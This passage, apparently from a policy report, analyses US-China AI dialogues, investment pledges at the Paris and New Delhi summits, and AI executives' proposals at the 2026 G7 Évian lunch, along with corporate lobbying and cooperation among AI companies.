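Critics in Washington also argue that a government that benefits from the present situation can prolong talks for years while it catches up, or use them to look responsible and head off binding rules. Kimmel, who takes this view seriously without sharing it, notes that either country could do this. A promise can also be too vague to enforce. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement soon broke down, partly because neither side would let the other judge its intentions. An agreement that relies on the phrase "human control" could run into the same problem.

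Spying is another concern. The former official assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. That reasoning is fair for points that participants have decided to make, but it doesn't cover what they let slip, and people are least careful at the informal dinners that Meserole found so useful for building trust. Chinese and American researchers also worry that what they say could later lose them a visa or damage their employer, so Xiao wants meetings in third countries or online, where they can speak without that fear.

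### Whether mutual interest is enough

The organisers of the Brookings dialogue accept that the two governments do not trust each other, but say that cooperation on these subjects rests on mutual interest instead. Neither country wants a software error to start a war, or a terrorist to use AI to make a virus. R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the American team, compares this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated over weapons they had pointed at each other. He adds that unofficial talks let governments explore an idea and still deny any connection with it.

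The argument is strongest for threats from third parties. If Chinese experts help Americans stop a terrorist group, China is safer too, and neither side needs to know the other's motives. Such topics ranked near the top when Kimmel combined his respondents' scores for value and feasibility.

The argument is less convincing for the incident channel. Suppose that an American model accidentally disrupts a Chinese power grid. Warning China would do the United States 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the warning reveals about the model. If China mistook the disruption for a deliberate attack and retaliated, the harm would be 10 units. If a warning always prevents retaliation, it is worth sending when the chance of retaliation without it is above 20%. If China believes only half of such warnings, that chance must be above 40%. If China believes one in five or fewer, a warning is never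 worth sending.

| Share of warnings the other side believes | Chance of retaliation above which a warning pays |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 40% |
| One in four | 80% |
| One in five or fewer | Never |

The numbers are invented, but players in the Green-Land exercise ran into the same problem. Both countries had an interest in avoiding a war over the dead pilot, but the explanation failed because nobody believed it. Mutual interest gives one government a reason to contact the other, but the other also needs a reason to believe the message, such as test records that existed before the accident or an investigation whose methods both militaries had accepted in advance. The Thailand group was drafting standards of that kind in 2024. If the two governments adopted them, they would have a basis for judging messages sent through an incident channel.

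## Business deals, lobbying and the role of company executives

American and Chinese negotiators kept chip exports out of their talks on AI incidents, but the host of a large summit often wants trade and investment most. Company executives attend these summits to meet presidents and ministers who can buy from them, regulate them or cut them off from foreign customers.

### The sums announced in Paris and New Delhi

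Most of the €109 billion that France announced around the Paris summit was for data centres, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models. The European Union announced a separate plan at the summit, called InvestAI. Nolan put the total for New Delhi at $200 billion, while the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone. The table lists some of the largest pledges.

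| Summit | Who pledged | Sum | Was it new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | EU and European companies (InvestAI) | €200 billion, of which €150 billion from companies | Partly; the first EU funds were to come from existing programmes |
| Paris | United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus | Yes, announced days before the summit |
| Paris | Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion by 2030 | Yes |
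| New Delhi | Reliance, an Indian conglomerate | $110 billion over seven years | Partly; it included data centres already under construction |
| New Delhi | Adani, an Indian conglomerate | $100 billion by 2035 | Partly; it extended an existing data-centre business |
| New Delhi | Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 across poorer countries | Partly; it included earlier plans |
| New Delhi | Google | $15 billion over five years | No; Google had announced it in October 2025 |

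Adding these figures up would be misleading. Adani is one of Google's partners for its Indian data centre, so their pledges may include some of the same buildings. Reliance's $110 billion comes to about $16 billion a year. An investor can also drop a pledge without penalty if demand falls or a site can't get enough electricity.

Little of the money is likely to have been spent so far. The developers of the Emirati-backed campus near Paris planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open it in 2028. In May 2025 the French government included roughly €20 billion of the Paris pledges in the total for Choose France, its yearly investment event, so some of the same money was announced twice. Outsiders have to track the rest project by project.

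The summits probably had more effect on when companies announced these investments than on whether they made them. France offered investors plentiful nuclear power, and India offered a huge market, with or without a summit. But a host that hopes to announce billions in investment on the closing day has a reason not to upset investors with strict rules.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. During the week of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic signed an agreement with Rwanda on using its models in health and education, and OpenAI agreed to use data centres built by the Indian group Tata. A government that uses one company's model in its clinics gets a useful service but may find it harder to act against that company later.

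### The guests at Évian

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Its leaders meet every year with those of the European Union, separately from the government AI summits. France hosted the 2026 meeting in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June and invited AI executives to a working lunch on the last day. This was the first time heads of AI companies had joined a session with G7 leaders (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026).

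The French president's office published the guest list before the summit, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The best-known guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also came. The other guests ran or represented smaller companies: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from Britain and Sarvam AI from India. Every G7 country therefore had at least one company at the summit.

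The executives had a lot at stake. *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two of the three leading companies were preparing to list their shares. Investors would want to know whether these companies could sell abroad. Five days before the lunch, the US government cast doubt on this by ordering Anthropic, on national security grounds, to keep foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order also covered non-Americans inside the United States, so Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. The company said the government's concern, a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, did not justify the order.

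### What the executives proposed

The lunch was closed to the press, and the fullest account comes from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* summarises what they said. Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted its members to have structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components among themselves, without China. He also wanted them to cooperate on intelligence and on countering the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

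Hassabis described the idea on the record as "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, quotes both men in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

Altman told leaders at the G7 that they needed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what AI can do, and help countries cooperate, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He did not say in that passage who should lead the forum or whether China could join. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that leaders from other countries had accepted that the United States could take the lead in setting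 standards.

All these proposals would have benefited the companies commercially. A coalition with agreed rules on access could have reopened foreign markets to Anthropic, and a chip trade that excluded China would have held back its Chinese competitors. Common standards would also spare every large developer from meeting different rules in each country. The proposals could still be good, since allies share an interest in stopping cyberattacks. But Amodei's version is a plan for cooperation among allies that would make cooperation with China harder. Six days before the lunch, France, the host, had included China in a video conference with the G7 on economic imbalances, so it was willing to involve Beijing on other subjects.

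### How Canada and the others answered

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two of CNBC's sources. His office did not immediately comment. On his way to Évian, Carney also said the Anthropic order showed a need to "build out and diversify", and earlier that month Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. These positions are compatible because a country that depends on American models gains from both a promise of access and a substitute in case the United States breaks that promise.

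President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and warned that American companies would lose value if access to their models could be switched off. France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that Macron also met Amodei privately. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit from Europeans using the best American models.

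The most practical idea was a "trusted partners" scheme. It would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models despite the restrictions, so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press about the lunch, "I think the consensus was we need something." President Donald Trump, who attended with his secretaries of the treasury, commerce and state, had the power to decide on access. In late July, many countries in Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, were still looking for reassurance about access, according to participants in a dialogue held by Tanner and colleagues.

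### What the leaders signed

The leaders adopted nine texts at Évian, on subjects including Ukraine, cancer and drug trafficking. None was about advanced AI or included the coalition or the trusted partners scheme. The largest business announcement was of 195 minerals projects, worth €64 billion, intended to make supplies of critical materials less dependent on a few countries.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) covers frontier AI in part of one paragraph. It contains two requests that officials could meet by holding a few more meetings. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with regulators, banks and technology companies, and they asked an existing group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate".

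A second text, on children's safety online, has firmer wording. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders wanted chatbots to have protective settings for under-18s by default, and supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. These evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety. Bitter cites the phrase as evidence of cooperation on AI in general, but the leaders did not agree in that sentence to common tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

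Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise it in September. His account deserves some weight because he chaired the discussion, but it went well beyond the signed texts, and the other leaders did not put their names to it.

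### What followed by November

In September Carney returned to the subject, saying it would make sense to have a global body for technology modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts that day. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

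The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement the French chair issued afterwards, which covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks before and after release. They wanted a coordinated approach to sharing information about incidents. They listed a dedicated high-level group as an option, but preferred to use existing bodies, including the network of AI safety institutes and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers voluntarily report their practices. By October, 31 organisations had answered the scheme's latest questionnaire, up from 19 in the first round.

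On 9 November Canada also published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Its signatories reaffirm a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

The October statement is the more informative result. It again included the severe dangers that the Paris and New Delhi declarations had left out, and the United States attended the meeting that produced it. The lunch may have helped by drawing the leaders' attention to frontier models, but the American order and the summer's AI incidents gave ministers strong reasons to include these dangers anyway. Four months of work on the coalition had produced a list of options.

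### The AI for Good Global Commission

Executives gained a more lasting role two weeks after Évian. On 2 July, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Benioff and the ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. According to Tanner and colleagues, they include leaders of countries including Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

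The commission first met on 8 July, during the AI for Good conference in Geneva. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU modelled it on an earlier broadband commission, which sets targets and publishes reports but can't make rules.

Connecting people to the internet would do a great deal of good and create customers for companies that sell chips, cloud computing and AI services. Since these aims mostly coincide, executives are well placed to help. They would have a conflict of interest, however, if the commission advised a poor country on whether to rent American computing power, use a free Chinese model or build its own. A president from a small country may also value contact with Nvidia or Microsoft too much to disagree with their executives in meetings.

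### Do companies shape the rules meant for them?

Critics say that companies use these meetings to influence the rules they will have to follow. Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026) reports that opponents held a counter-summit in Geneva on AI and inequality while the G7 leaders gathered. All the lunch guests named by Newsday and The Next Web were executives. Trade unions and consumer groups had no comparable meeting with the seven heads of government.

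Bletchley Park was less one-sided, with industry making up about a third of the British list of participants. But attendance figures don't show how much preparation companies can afford. On 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris, technology trade associations from all the G7 countries and the EU presented joint recommendations on growth and competitiveness. Their alliance exists to ensure that the industry "is at the G7 table", according to techUK's *TECH7 2026 Joint Statement* (2026).

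Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Seven mentioned status, meaning officials' tendency to defer to people they admire. Executives can use all three at a summit. The study reports experts' beliefs, but it does not measure how often companies succeeded.

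TIME reported in June 2023, citing lobbying documents, that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials to soften the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for global regulation. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament later approved did not treat them that way. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI influenced the text.

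Organisers may also protect executives from criticism. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane said that shortly before her keynote at AI for Good in July 2025, the organisers asked her to remove material, including a slide critical of technology leaders. Companies help pay for the event, but that does not prove a sponsor requested the change.

However, executives seem better able to get a subject discussed than to get governments to agree on it, at least when the executives want different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met privately with the French president and had a seat near the American president, yet no leader signed on to the coalition he wanted. At the time, his company's best models were offline on a government's orders. After the 2025 Paris summit, Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI, but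 the next declaration contained even less about them.

### Why the builders should be there

The best reply to the critics is that governments can't write sensible rules without the people who build the systems. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do months before anyone else. Its chief executive can also change how the company works the day after a closed dialogue, which no professor or campaigner there can do. At Évian, though, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

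This is a good argument for governments to hear executives, but not for hearing them alone or letting them draft the rules. When a company tells a minister that its model is safe, the minister needs someone independent to check. Participants in the July dialogue held by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders could see little of how frontier developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies chose to publish. They wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, and suggested separate requirements for what companies must tell the public and what they must tell those evaluators. The hosts could easily have invited such evaluators to the same lunch.

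### Accepting the offer and making it enforceable

Wheeler would accept the executives' offer of common standards, but he would have governments and civil society help write them and require companies to obey them. He considers the offer self-serving but thinks the companies have a legitimate complaint about conflicting national rules.

Wheeler's argument depends on a distinction between technical and behavioural standards. Technical standards specify how systems work together. AI companies are already developing them for connecting models to outside tools and for communication between AI agents. Behavioural standards would cover how companies treat others. For instance, one might require a company that controls scarce computing power to give smaller developers access, and to let auditors check whether it did. Wheeler fears that companies would prefer to stop at technical standards, which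 solve their own problems and let governments appear to be acting.

Wheeler offers two precedents from finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering. It can blacklist countries that fail to meet them, which makes foreign banks reluctant to deal with those countries. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers from a group of countries larger than the G7 founded the committee in 1974, though Wheeler credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. The difference matters for his argument because the strict rules of 2010 came from people who had worked together for decades, and a new AI body would have no such history.

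Enforcement would also be harder in AI than in banking. Several G7 countries have large banks, so they could all help punish a country that broke the rules. The leading AI developers are nearly all American, and the other members could mainly threaten to close their markets to models they badly want. The EU's market is large enough for it to try, as it has done with the AI Act. The US government, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to agree to any stronger arrangement.

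Wheeler's examples also deal mainly with competition. Giving more developers access to powerful models and computers would weaken the largest companies, but it could make dangerous abilities harder to contain. A standard for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be a better first choice for the G7. Every member has a reason to want it, and the institutes have already learned how much results depend on the testing method. Wheeler's two conditions would also improve that standard, since companies would otherwise choose both the test and the pass mark. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied just over half the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Brookings, which published Wheeler's article, receives donations from Google and Meta, though neither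 company would welcome the article's proposals.

### Do executives who meet cooperate more?

The heads of the leading companies have met at several summits and have often been hostile to each other there. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman, who was in Paris, refused and offered to buy Musk's social network for a tenth of that sum. In New Delhi a year later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the executives on stage join hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, did not hold hands. That month their companies had quarrelled publicly over advertising. Anthropic had also given $20 million to an American political group that supports AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a rival group that opposes many state laws on AI.

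The same companies do cooperate on some things. At the Paris summit, Google, OpenAI and others launched ROOST, a non-profit that gives away software for detecting child abuse material and other harmful content. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up a foundation to maintain shared standards for AI agents. Anthropic gave the foundation the Model Context Protocol, its method for connecting models to other software, which OpenAI had adopted in March. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025, independently of any summit.

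ROOST is the only one of these projects that can plausibly be credited to a summit, and even there the summit probably contributed mainly a deadline and an audience. Customers wanted software that worked with every model, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt its rival's protocol whether or not Altman and Amodei ever met. In these cases the companies gained from cooperating even as fierce competitors, and each could see whether the others had done their part.

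The executives find it harder to agree on slowing down or sharing access to their best models, and a public share listing would add to the pressure not to hold back. At Évian, Amodei and Hassabis supported the same coalition even though they run competing companies. But they were asking governments to act, which required neither company to give anything up at that stage, and Altman arrived with his own proposal. There would be stronger evidence that such meetings build cooperation if the companies made a joint commitment that required each of them to give something up, such as delaying comparable models until the same outside testers had finished with all of them.
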